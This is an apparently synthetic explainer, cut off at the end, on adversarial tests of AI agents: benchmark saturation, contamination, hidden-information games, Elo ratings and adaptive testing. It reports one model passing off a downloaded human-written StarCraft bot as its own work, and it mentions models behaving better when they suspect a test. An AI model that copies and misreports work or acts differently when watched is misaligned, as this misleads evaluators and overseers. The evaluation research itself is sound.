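# Hidden information and opponent-scaled difficulty in adversarial tests of AI agents

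## What are hidden information and opponent-scaled difficulty, and what problem do they address?

An adversarial evaluation tests an AI agent by setting it against an opponent that gains when the agent fails. An agent here is a language model that acts step by step, picking moves, writing code or sending messages, and each choice affects what it faces next. The opponent is usually another model, but sometimes an ordinary program such as a chess engine. Most AI testing instead uses static benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed questions or tasks and report the share each gets right.

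Designers of adversarial tests have two tools to keep them hard as models improve. One is hidden information, meaning something relevant to success that one party knows and another does not, like the cards in a poker player's hand. Some researchers call this "information asymmetry." The other is opponent-scaled difficulty, where the test gets harder because the opponent gets stronger, so nobody has to write harder tasks. Both tools address the problem that static benchmarks become too easy as models improve, lately within months.

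### How static benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how improving models learn to answer the easy questions first, and a question that every serious model answers correctly doesn't help show which model is better. The comparison then depends on a shrinking set of hard questions.

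Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made this measurable in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top models bunch together at a low score, they call it stagnation, since a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

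That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. For a 500-question test on which the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%, their index is about 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If the formula used all 500 questions, the index would fall below 0.01, in the lowest of their five classes. In their own sensitivity check, switching from √n to n left fewer than one benchmark in five in its original class but barely changed the order of the benchmarks, so the ranking deserves more trust than the figure of "nearly half".

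Saturation was still forcing redesigns in late 2026. On October 27 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. One of them, CritPt v2, began with 70 research-level physics questions. Seven frontier models had solved 30 of these in all five attempts at launch, so the firm dropped those 30 and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra already scores 72% on those 40.

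If a test validly measures a skill, models clustered near the top score may have mastered it, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. But a saturated test can no longer show that a model lacks an ability, and safety arguments often need evidence of this kind. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers had used benchmark scores as evidence that their models fell short of dangerous capability thresholds, and how that evidence was running out by early 2026.

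The research group METR had the same problem with its "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the task set, leaving few long tasks to make the estimate more precise. The problem apparently persisted in November, since the full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

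Contamination is a different failure, in which test material or close copies of it reach a model during training, so the score partly reflects memory. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a test built from 500 real bug reports and similar issues from 12 public Python projects. The model must resolve each issue by changing the code, and the project's own tests grade the result. AI developers also train models on public projects.

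OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment on how much of the benchmark had leaked to models. GPT-5 received each task with the original human fix, then spent 15 turns trying different prompts to draw out what another model remembered. All three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced a fix or the exact problem text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID number. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI published striking examples without a rate, and how much the leak raised the models' scores remains unknown.

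OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. They judged 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, to be so badly specified or tested that solving them was extremely difficult or impossible. Yet one of SWE-bench's creators wrote on Hacker News that the top score was 93.9%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only about 30, so it must have passed at least 50 of the tasks judged nearly impossible. Either memorised fixes or good guesses about what the hidden tests checked would explain this.

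OpenAI first responded by recommending a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI had presented the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* as contamination-resistant, and the best model at the time scored 23.3%. The top score rose to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

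### The two tools

A test has opponent-scaled difficulty when it gets harder as the opponent gets better. A chess player who beats everyone at the local club faces harder games at a regional tournament, under the same rules, because the opponents are stronger. In adaptive testing, by contrast, a computer picks each question from a calibrated pool according to how well the test-taker has done so far. This uses questions more efficiently, but someone has to write the hard ones in advance, and a good enough test-taker runs out of them. A stronger chess opponent creates harder positions just by playing well, so nobody has to prepare them.

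The other tool is hidden information, as in poker. A player holding a pair of tens cannot look up whether to bet, because the right choice depends on the opponent's face-down cards and on how that opponent tends to bet with good and bad hands. Game theorists call poker an imperfect-information game because players cannot see the whole state, unlike in chess, a perfect-information game where everything is on the board. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform where language models play each other, includes both games, along with Werewolf, in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and try to talk the others out of suspecting them.

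A test can have hidden information without opponent-scaled difficulty, or the reverse. Chess has no hidden information, but it gets harder as opponents improve. Minesweeper hides the mines and has no opponent. Poker against improving models has both features, and designers who want a test that lasts often combine them.

Neither hidden information nor opponent-scaled difficulty prevents a model from having studied the game. Many books and websites cover chess openings and poker strategy, and a model may have trained on all of them. But against a live opponent, the right move depends on what the other side does, so memorising solutions helps much less than it does on a fixed set of bug reports.

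### The claim that such tests never saturate

*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026), first posted in November 2025 and revised the following February, makes the case most boldly. It introduces SQUID GAME, an elimination tournament for language models with six levels modelled on the Korean television drama. Chen and colleagues object that ordinary benchmarks leak into training data, and that standard prompts contain everything the model needs, so the test measures what a model knows but reveals little about what it can do under uncertainty. They also suspect that models learn a test's style and usual solution patterns without ever seeing the actual questions. In response, they offer a "never-saturating" environment in which "the difficulty automatically scales with the opponent's intelligence".

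Other researchers who build such tests are sometimes more careful. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write in the body of their report that games are "less subject to saturation" as models improve, though their abstract makes the stronger claim of "preventing performance saturation". *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same platform two months later, warns that a one-time game benchmark "can go stale" when models, prompts and software change around it. The SWE-bench creator wrote on Hacker News that all benchmarks, and all benchmark paradigms, saturate eventually.

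Part of the strong claim is true by arithmetic. In a two-player game where a win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, the average score across a full round of matches is always 50%, however good the players get. Scores therefore cannot all be near 100%, as they can on a quiz. But a test is also saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models, and a fixed average doesn't prevent that. Two models that draw every game are as hard to separate as two that both score 99% on an exam. Whether the strong claim holds therefore depends on the game and the players.

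### Turning wins into ratings

A raw win rate means little when players have faced different opponents, so most head-to-head tests report Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each player 50%. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger player about 64%, a gap of 200 about 76%, and a gap of 400 about 91%.

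The ratings usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength g and sets the chance that A beats B at g_A/(g_A + g_B). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable, with a draw counted as half a win for each side.

Plomecka and colleagues convert a strength g to a rating R with the formula R = 400 log₁₀ g. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry fraction gives the Elo formula. Because of the factor of 400, a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. The stronger side is then expected to win ten times for every loss, or about 91% of the time (10/11).

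The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, and someone has to choose the zero point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give the lowest-rated model a 0. That works for a single tournament, but the whole scale shifts if a weaker model joins later. Plomecka and colleagues instead use a fixed point, called an anchor. When they update their table, they hold fixed the average rating of baseline models that have not changed. Without an anchor, a rating only places a model relative to the opponents it was rated against, and if they all improve equally, their ratings don't change.

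### Hidden from whom?

"Hidden information" can describe quite different designs, depending on who is kept in the dark.

When a game hides information, players have to reason about what they can't see, such as the other players' cards in poker or their roles in Werewolf. The organisers can publish the rules, the software and every past game without giving away the next one, because each new game has new hidden cards or roles.

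Hiding the test from developers serves another purpose, which is to keep its contents out of training data. Such a test is called a private benchmark. The practice is spreading. Private test sets or withheld answers now account for 60% of the rebuilt index from Artificial Analysis, a majority for the first time. It is unclear whether this prevents saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion.

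Designers can also hide information from the model under test. In SWE-bench, the model never sees the tests that will grade its code, because it could otherwise write code that passes them without fixing the problem. In safety testing, the more sensitive information is the fact that the model is being tested. If the model recognises or suspects this, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

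A test can hide information from one of these parties and be completely open with the others. In a poker tournament between models, the code may be public and both players may be told that they are in a benchmark, but neither can see the other's cards. A private coding benchmark can give the model the complete project and a clear description of the job, but keep the tasks secret from the company that trained the model.

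## What can be hidden from an opponent, and what does hiding it test?

Most hidden-information games conceal the state of play, such as the other player's cards or the unexplored part of a map. Players have to estimate what they can't see and revise that estimate as clues come in. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tests this with a war game in which each side sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. Werewolf hides roles and goals instead, and the villagers have to infer them from talk and votes.

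A test can hide a fact, the rules or the opponent's identity. In *AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026), one model questions another to get a secret out of it, which tests the first model's skill in questioning and the second's discretion. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, hides the rules, so the agent has to experiment to find out what its actions do. In Age of LLM, the opponent can be any model from a pool and the prompt doesn't name it, so a player has to judge from its moves and messages how aggressive or honest it is.

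### Kuhn poker

In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (passes). After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet, and the first player must then call or fold if there is a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

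With the cards face up, this game is trivial. The player with the lower card folds to any bet and gains nothing by betting, so the player with the higher card always wins exactly one chip. Each player holds the higher card half the time, so both break even on average.

Suppose the cards are now face down, the second player holds the queen, and the first player bets. The first player must have the jack or the king. If the second player folds, they lose one chip. If they call, they win two chips against the jack and lose two against the king. If p is the chance that the bettor has the jack, the expected result of calling is 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. That equals −1, the result of folding, when p is 1/4.

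A first player who bets only with the king gains nothing from the bet when the opponent has the queen, because the opponent should always fold. If more than a quarter of the bets are bluffs with the jack, an opponent with the queen should always call, and the bluffs lose money. The first player avoids both problems by betting the king exactly three times as often as the jack. The betting rate with the king can't exceed 100%, so the bluffing rate with the jack can be anything from 0 to 1/3. Every rate in that range does equally well against a perfect opponent.

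A first player who chooses a rate of 0 opens every hand with a check, but still has to randomise later and should call a bet with the queen one time in three. The second player should bluff with the jack a third of the time after a check, and call a bet with the queen a third of the time. The table gives the first player's average result, in chips, for each of the six equally likely deals.

| First player | Second player | Cards face up | Cards face down |
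| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −1 | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | −1/18 |

Hiding the cards makes the first player lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against perfect play, even with the best strategy. The loss comes from hands where the first player holds the queen, sometimes folding it to a bluff and sometimes calling and losing an extra chip to a king.

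A lookup table with one best move for each situation does worse. For example, a first player might always bet the king, check the other two cards and call with the queen. An opponent who knows this folds to every bet, never bluffs and bets only with the king, and wins an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. No other fixed rule does better against an opponent who knows it, so playing predictably at least triples the first player's loss.

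In Kuhn poker the two players face only 12 different situations between them, so a table of probabilities is enough to play it, and a model may well have memorised such a table. Full-scale poker has far too many situations for anyone to list in a table.

The perfect strategy also isn't the most profitable one against a flawed opponent. A player holding the queen should fold to every bet if the opponent never bluffs, and call every bet if the opponent bluffs constantly. The cards and rules are the same in both cases, so the player needs a correct belief about the opponent to know which to do.

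### A war game under fog

Age of LLM puts two language models on a grid 13 squares wide and 7 high, with a mountain barrier down the middle. Each model has a base, builds mines, tanks and drones, and tries to destroy the other base. Either tanks or a nuclear bomb can destroy a base, but the bomb requires 25 units of uranium, a finished silo and a scout's sighting of the enemy base. The models can also send each other messages and propose a ceasefire, a surrender or a peace that ends the match as a draw.

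A model sees enemy units only while they are in range of its own units or buildings. It keeps a record of the enemy buildings it has seen, though these may have changed since. It never sees the enemy's uranium stockpile, and a launch stays hidden until the bomb lands. Ricci keeps the game's code private, generates a new map for each match and varies the opponent among a pool of 15 models, so that no model can memorise a winning opening. The models have no memory of earlier matches, so each has to assess its opponent within a game that lasts about 18 turns.

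Ricci reports 54 matches, of which 46 ended with a nuclear strike, four with a tank conquest, three with a surrender and one with a peace. The rules changed several times over these matches. Nuclear strikes still decided 28 (78%) of the 36 matches after the largest change, which halved the strength of the bases.

The loser never launched a bomb in any of the 46 nuclear matches. Ricci attributes this mainly to the rules, rather than to a failure to deter or retaliate, because the loser had no way to know that a bomb was coming. Hiding something tests a player's inference only if it leaves clues, and a launch in these matches left none. The uranium stockpile is also hidden, but a player can estimate it because each mine adds one unit per turn and a scout can count the mines.

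The only peace came from a threat about hidden uranium. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units and a working silo, and that GLM could accept a draw or face defeat. GLM, which had 11 units, found the threat credible and took the draw. DeepSeek had exaggerated only slightly, since it had 24 units and would probably have reached 25 a turn later. Still, GLM faced the same problem as a player holding the queen in Kuhn poker, who has to judge how often a bet like this one is a bluff.

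Ricci concludes that the rate of illegal moves measures how well a model keeps track of a hidden board. The game engine rejected 295 of the models' 5,258 actions. About 58% of the rejected actions involved squares the model couldn't see, units that didn't exist or targets that weren't there.

This is open to doubt, partly because the engine does much of the tracking. The model starts afresh each turn and receives the current visible board, the results of its last turn and the record of messages. The largest group of errors, 101 actions, involved squares outside the model's view, and some of these were probably mistakes about the order of actions. The prompt describes how a model that knows exactly where everything is can still make this error, by moving a scout away and then trying to build on the square that only the scout could see. The error rate was also only weakly correlated with winning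 (−0.35 across 15 models), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate, 1.1%, and lost three of its five matches.

The ranking of the models is even less certain. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 59% to 100%. The other models played between three and 15 matches each, against different mixes of opponents. The prompt also contained two tactical hints, about scouting early and pushing tanks forward, which Ricci later removed. Ricci recommends at least 20 matches for each pairing, with the sides swapped. Covering all 105 pairings of 15 models would take 2,100 matches, almost 40 times as many as the 54 played.

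### Extracting and protecting a secret

Sakhawat and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small model with 8 billion parameters, play two conversation games in pairs. In the first, one model (the seeker) tried to make the other (the holder) reveal or confirm a secret such as "The alarm code ends with 42". The holder could be vague or change the subject but could not lie. The second was a version of Twenty Questions. The holder had a secret word and could answer only yes, no or maybe, and the seeker had 15 turns to ask questions before it had to guess.

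Holders won 380 of the 439 games, or 86.6%. In about half of the first kind of game, the seeker already knew the secret and only had to get the holder to confirm it. These seekers succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for seekers who started with no information. The higher figure matters more to anyone relying on a model to keep a secret, because a real attacker often already has a good guess.

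Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that models are much better at protecting information than at extracting it. The gap in ratings between the two roles, about 256 Elo points on average, reflects the design of the games as well as the models' abilities, because extracting is the harder job. A holder can win by being evasive, while a seeker with no starting point has to find an arbitrary fact, such as a broken chair, by chance. Even a very skilled human questioner might lose most of these games.

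Comparing models within the same role avoids this problem. The six models' ratings ranged from 1,298 to 1,444 as seekers, but only from 1,626 to 1,631 as holders. The games separated the models by their skill at questioning but hardly at all by their skill at keeping a secret. The holder role looks saturated, even though every game had an opponent and a secret.

Many seekers in the word game also lost by breaking a rule, not by failing at deduction. They were not allowed to ask about a specific object ("Is it a chair?") before their final guess, and 62 of the 150 games ended because the seeker did. Seekers won 25% of the other 88 games, compared with 14.7% of all games. Llama 4 Maverick broke the rule in 72% of its games and Qwen3-235B never did, so a seeker's score depended heavily on how well it followed instructions.

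### Should the odds be secret too?

The word game withheld the list of possible secrets from the seekers. The secret was always one of 100 nouns in ten categories, but the printed prompt describes it only as a concrete, physical object. A seeker that knew the list could in principle find the word with seven yes-or-no questions, which are enough to distinguish 128 possibilities. A seeker without the list has to guess what kind of word the designers would choose, and their choices included "eyelash" and "skeleton" as well as "chair" and "apple".

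This would break a reasonable design rule, under which players should know the rules and the probabilities, and only the particular draw should be hidden. In poker, for example, players know what is in the deck but not how the cards were dealt.

The argument for the rule is that an undisclosed set-up makes the score depend on what the agent assumes about the designer. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the queen, and the opponent always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time. With the normal deck, a quarter of those bets are bluffs, and calling and folding are equally good. If the opponent is twice as likely to hold a jack as a king, 40% of the bets are bluffs and the player should call. If a king is twice as likely, only one bet in seven is a bluff and the player should fold. Two agents that reason perfectly but guess differently about the deck will make opposite moves, and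 one will score higher through luck.

An agent that knows nothing about the pool of opponents might prepare for an expert or for a program that moves at random, and its score would depend on whether it guessed correctly. The designer can describe the pool and still hide which opponent the agent is facing.

Age of LLM mostly follows the rule, since its prompt explains the game in detail and each match is played on a new hidden map. The exception is the map's symmetry. Ricci writes that the prompt never discloses it, but the printed prompt tells both players that their territories "have the same shape" and gives the coordinates of both bases. It doesn't say whether the enemy's mineral deposits mirror the player's own. If they do at the start, a model that assumes this can send its scout straight to them while a more cautious model has to search, and the difference between their scores would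 have little to do with skill.

In *Desiderata*, its guide for task designers, METR also rules out tasks that might unfairly confuse the agent, and asks designers to keep randomness in the scoring low. Its call for submissions, *Bounty diverse hard tasks for LLM agents*, requires a second person who knows only the prompt to attempt the task and check that the instructions aren't ambiguous. Yet METR also wants to test whether agents can work out how unfamiliar systems behave, and a designer can't test that while explaining the system in the prompt.

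### When finding the rules is the test

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difficulty comes from hiding the rules. It used 70 small text games in which the player sees a short string of characters and presses keys to change it, without knowing what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the rule is that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games without the rules, and 69 when given a short description of the rules and the goal, with no advice on strategy.

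Almost all of the difficulty for this model, then, was in finding the rules rather than playing by them. That is what the designer of a discovery test wants, but a strategy game with hidden rules might measure mostly rule-finding and very little strategy. The experiment used only one model, on games built to make discovery hard, so the effect is likely to be smaller elsewhere.

Battleday and colleagues have two ways of avoiding the problem of guessing about the designer. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt without knowing the rules, so the clues are sufficient. Many games also have a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up moves, so an agent with a wrong theory can discover its mistake, unlike a poker player who faces one bet from an unknown deck.

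ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as the third in a series of reasoning benchmarks. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of available actions. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent is not told what the objects represent, how its actions affect them or what completes a level. The agent faces no opponent, so the test is not an adversarial evaluation.

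Its scoring brings back some of the guessing. According to *VISTA* (2026), a completed level earns full credit if the agent matches the number of actions in the human baseline, which comes from first-time players. It earns up to 115% for fewer actions and only partial credit for more. An agent whose first theory happens to be right therefore scores higher than one that uses extra actions to check its theory. Battleday and colleagues chose not to score the number of steps, because they didn't want to penalise experiments.

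Models mastered ARC-AGI-3 within about six months. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The score depended on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and reads its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves.

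The gap remained in the results the foundation released on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% on the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

Memory probably matters this much because the rules are hidden. Without instructions, an agent can learn how the game works only from its own past experiments, and if the harness discards its reasoning, it has to work out the same rules again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example from July, a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI picked that game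 to make its point, but the foundation's own results for later models show the same pattern.

An agent can also keep its own records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. Its agents test each theory with a short series of moves, then write the confirmed rules and rejected theories in files to consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

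ARC-AGI-3 doesn't cover every kind of discovery. Battleday and colleagues argue that part of its difficulty is visual and that its underlying rules are fairly simple. When they translated five of its games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as humans. Prime Agent, a system running Claude Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games it did no better than Opus 5 with a basic harness. In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, the best basic-harness result was a win on only 9 of those 20 games.

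Harder rules can therefore keep a discovery test useful for longer, but people have to write them. The ARC Prize Foundation is already developing ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027.

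## How does difficulty rise with the opponent, and where does it stop rising?

Difficulty rises with the opponent only while there is opposition near the agent's own level. That opposition can be another current model, a program from a fixed ladder, a question from a calibrated pool or a task from a generator that makes new ones. Each source runs out at a different point. Some games also limit difficulty because perfect play is possible.

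### Playing other current models

The simplest design is a pool of current models that play one another, with new models joining as they come out. Plomecka and colleagues began with 23 models on Game Arena, the Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform, and had rated 39 by November 11, 2026. GPT-5.5 led the first ranking. Based on the ratings, its expected score against its strongest rival, Claude Opus 5, was 59%. By November its strongest rival was Gemini 4 Carbon, and its expected score was 31%. The test became harder for GPT-5.5 because a stronger opponent had joined the pool, although GPT-5.5 was the same model and nobody had written a harder game.

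The top-rated model in a pool has no stronger opponent to face until someone releases one. Gemini 4 Carbon is in this position, with an overall rating 63 points above that of its closest rival, Gemini 4 Argon.

A knock-out tournament gets harder as it goes on because the winners of each round play each other in the next. SQUID GAME, the six-level tournament, also eliminates models along the way. A knock-out with 64 entrants takes six rounds and 63 matches, while having every pair play once would take 2,016 matches.

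The saving reduces accuracy. A model rated 200 points above everyone else wins each match about 76% of the time, so it wins all six matches only about 19% of the time. Half the entrants leave after a single match, which gives almost no evidence of how strong they are. Many chess tournaments instead use the Swiss system, which eliminates nobody and pairs players with similar scores in each round.

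### Why close contests are worth more

Pairing players of similar strength also makes each result more informative. In a game without draws, if the stronger side wins with probability P, the information from one result about the rating gap is proportional to P(1 − P). This quantity is largest when P is 0.5 and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), a paper on adaptive testing of language models, derives the same quantity from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome.

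P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.0475 at a 95% chance of winning, so a tester needs about five times as many games to measure the skill gap equally well. This is because a heavy favourite's win rate changes little when its skill changes. Ten extra rating points raise a 50% chance of winning to 51.4%, but a 95% chance only to 95.3%. The results also vary less by chance at 95%, but not by enough to make up for this.

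| Stronger side's chance of winning | Rating gap | P(1 − P) | Games needed to match 100 even ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 76% | 200 | 0.183 | 137 |
| 91% | 400 | 0.083 | 303 |
| 95% | 512 | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 798 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

The table also applies when the agent is the weaker side. An opponent that beats the agent 95% of the time is hard, but it measures the agent no better than an opponent that loses 95% of the time.

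Closely matched models take the most games to rank, even though each game between them gives the most information. Suppose a tester wants the measured gap to be 1.645 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to 95% confidence about which model is better. If the true gap is 500 points, this takes about seven games on average. If it is 40 points, it takes about 200. Each game between the closer pair gives about five times as much information, but the gap is 12.5 times smaller, which by itself would multiply the number of games needed by 12.5 squared, or about 156.

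### Ladders of fixed programs

A designer can also test an agent against a series of fixed programs, each stronger than the last, and record the strongest one it beats. Chess engines suit this because limiting how far ahead they search makes them weaker. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2024) used the numbered difficulty levels of the strategy game's built-in computer opponent. Most of the ten language models in the study beat level 5.

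*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) sets up a much harder ladder in an older game, StarCraft: Brood War. In this real-time game, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all of the other side's buildings. Each language model gets one hour to write a C++ program, called a bot, that plays in its place. During that hour, the model can compile the bot, run practice games and read their logs. Whatever is in its folder at the end is its entry.

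Nine models each did this five times, producing 45 bots. Each bot played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents: three simple demonstration bots and ten competitive bots written by people. A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots.

GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39, which McPheeters treats as a tie. That seems right, since the scores of Gemini 4 Argon's five bots spanned 18 points.

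GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. That win rate implies a gap of roughly 450 rating points. McPheeters concludes that the benchmark shows no signs of saturating.

This is correct for one-hour bots, but difficulty stops rising at the strongest fixed opponents. A model that always beat Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain would have no stronger opponent to face, and its score could not go above 100. In an earlier version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) had the models' bots play each other as well as the fixed ones, and fitted Elo ratings to all the games. The October version dropped the games between models, so a stronger generation of models no longer makes the test harder for anyone. This change lets McPheeters score a new model without replaying the others, and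 compare scores across generations more directly.

The one-hour limit also explains some of the gap to the top. In the September report, McPheeters wrote that leading reasoning models now benefit significantly from working longer than an hour, and announced plans for longer versions.

A live StarSkirmish event in early October also hints that the top of the ladder may be closer than the 7% figure suggests. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reported that GPT-6 Astra took a bot written by a human, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 identified as Stardust in *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). The model had struggled all day before it downloaded Stardust's code and entered it as its own. McPheeters removed the copied code and let the model continue. A few hours later, he said that the repaired bot could beat top-tier entrants, but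 this was a remark about a live event, not a measured win rate.

The incident also shows that when a ladder is built from public programs, an agent can download the strongest one. A copy of Stardust would have scored 100 on the September scale, because Stardust's own rating defined 100. The October benchmark prevents this by turning off web access during the hour.

McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing those bots early, while their own bots were still losing. But better models may choose stronger opponents to practise against, and nine models are too few to tell whether the practice itself raised scores. And Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

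### Matching questions to the model

Computerised adaptive testing replaces the ladder of programs with a ladder of questions. It rests on item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing that place test-takers and questions on the same scale. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a question in place of the opponent. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

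The information in one answer is a²P(1 − P). A question at the right level therefore gives more information than one that is too easy or too hard, and at the same P, doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. After each answer, the test updates its estimate of θ and selects the unused question with the most information at the new estimate.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to six standard benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the published results of 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points in each model's training, and compared their method with the usual practice of asking random questions and reporting the share answered correctly.

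Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the scores were informative beyond the benchmark by using them to predict each model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions, their method reduced the average error from 20.0 ranks to 10.1. With 500 questions, it reduced the error only from 9.1 to 8.3, so its main benefit is that fewer questions are needed.

With ten questions, more than half of the improvement came from scoring with the item-response model, which brought the error down to 14.1 on randomly chosen questions. Choosing the questions adaptively mattered more for noise, meaning how much a score varied between neighbouring points in training. With 500 questions, adaptive choice roughly halved the noise, while item-response scoring alone slightly increased it.

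The method can also stop once it has measured a model precisely enough. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, because these tend to be poor at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a random sample of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive sample contained 0.01.

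Hofmann and colleagues report that their method delays saturation, which they define more narrowly than usual as the point where a model's score stops rising as its training continues. On HellaSwag, their method raised the correlation between training stage and score for one 7-billion-parameter model from 0.91 to 0.99. This shows that the hard questions still contained information that a plain percentage had obscured, but the method does not create harder questions.

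Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rank questions that none of the 102 calibration models solved. The item-response model assigns all of these questions the same maximum difficulty, whether they are slightly or vastly too hard. A new model that is better than all 102 quickly reaches them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with results from newer models. That would rank the remaining questions, but the test still couldn't measure how capable a model is if it answers all of them correctly.

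*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks. If nearly every model handles a request safely, P is close to 1 and the procedure will tend to skip that request. Skipping it is efficient for ranking models by their average safety, but a tester looking for rare and serious failures may need to send such requests thousands of times.

### Generating tasks at the right level

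A question pool that people write in advance will run out, so some researchers train another agent to make the tasks. Rewarding this agent whenever the solver fails teaches it to make impossible tasks, such as a maze with no exit.

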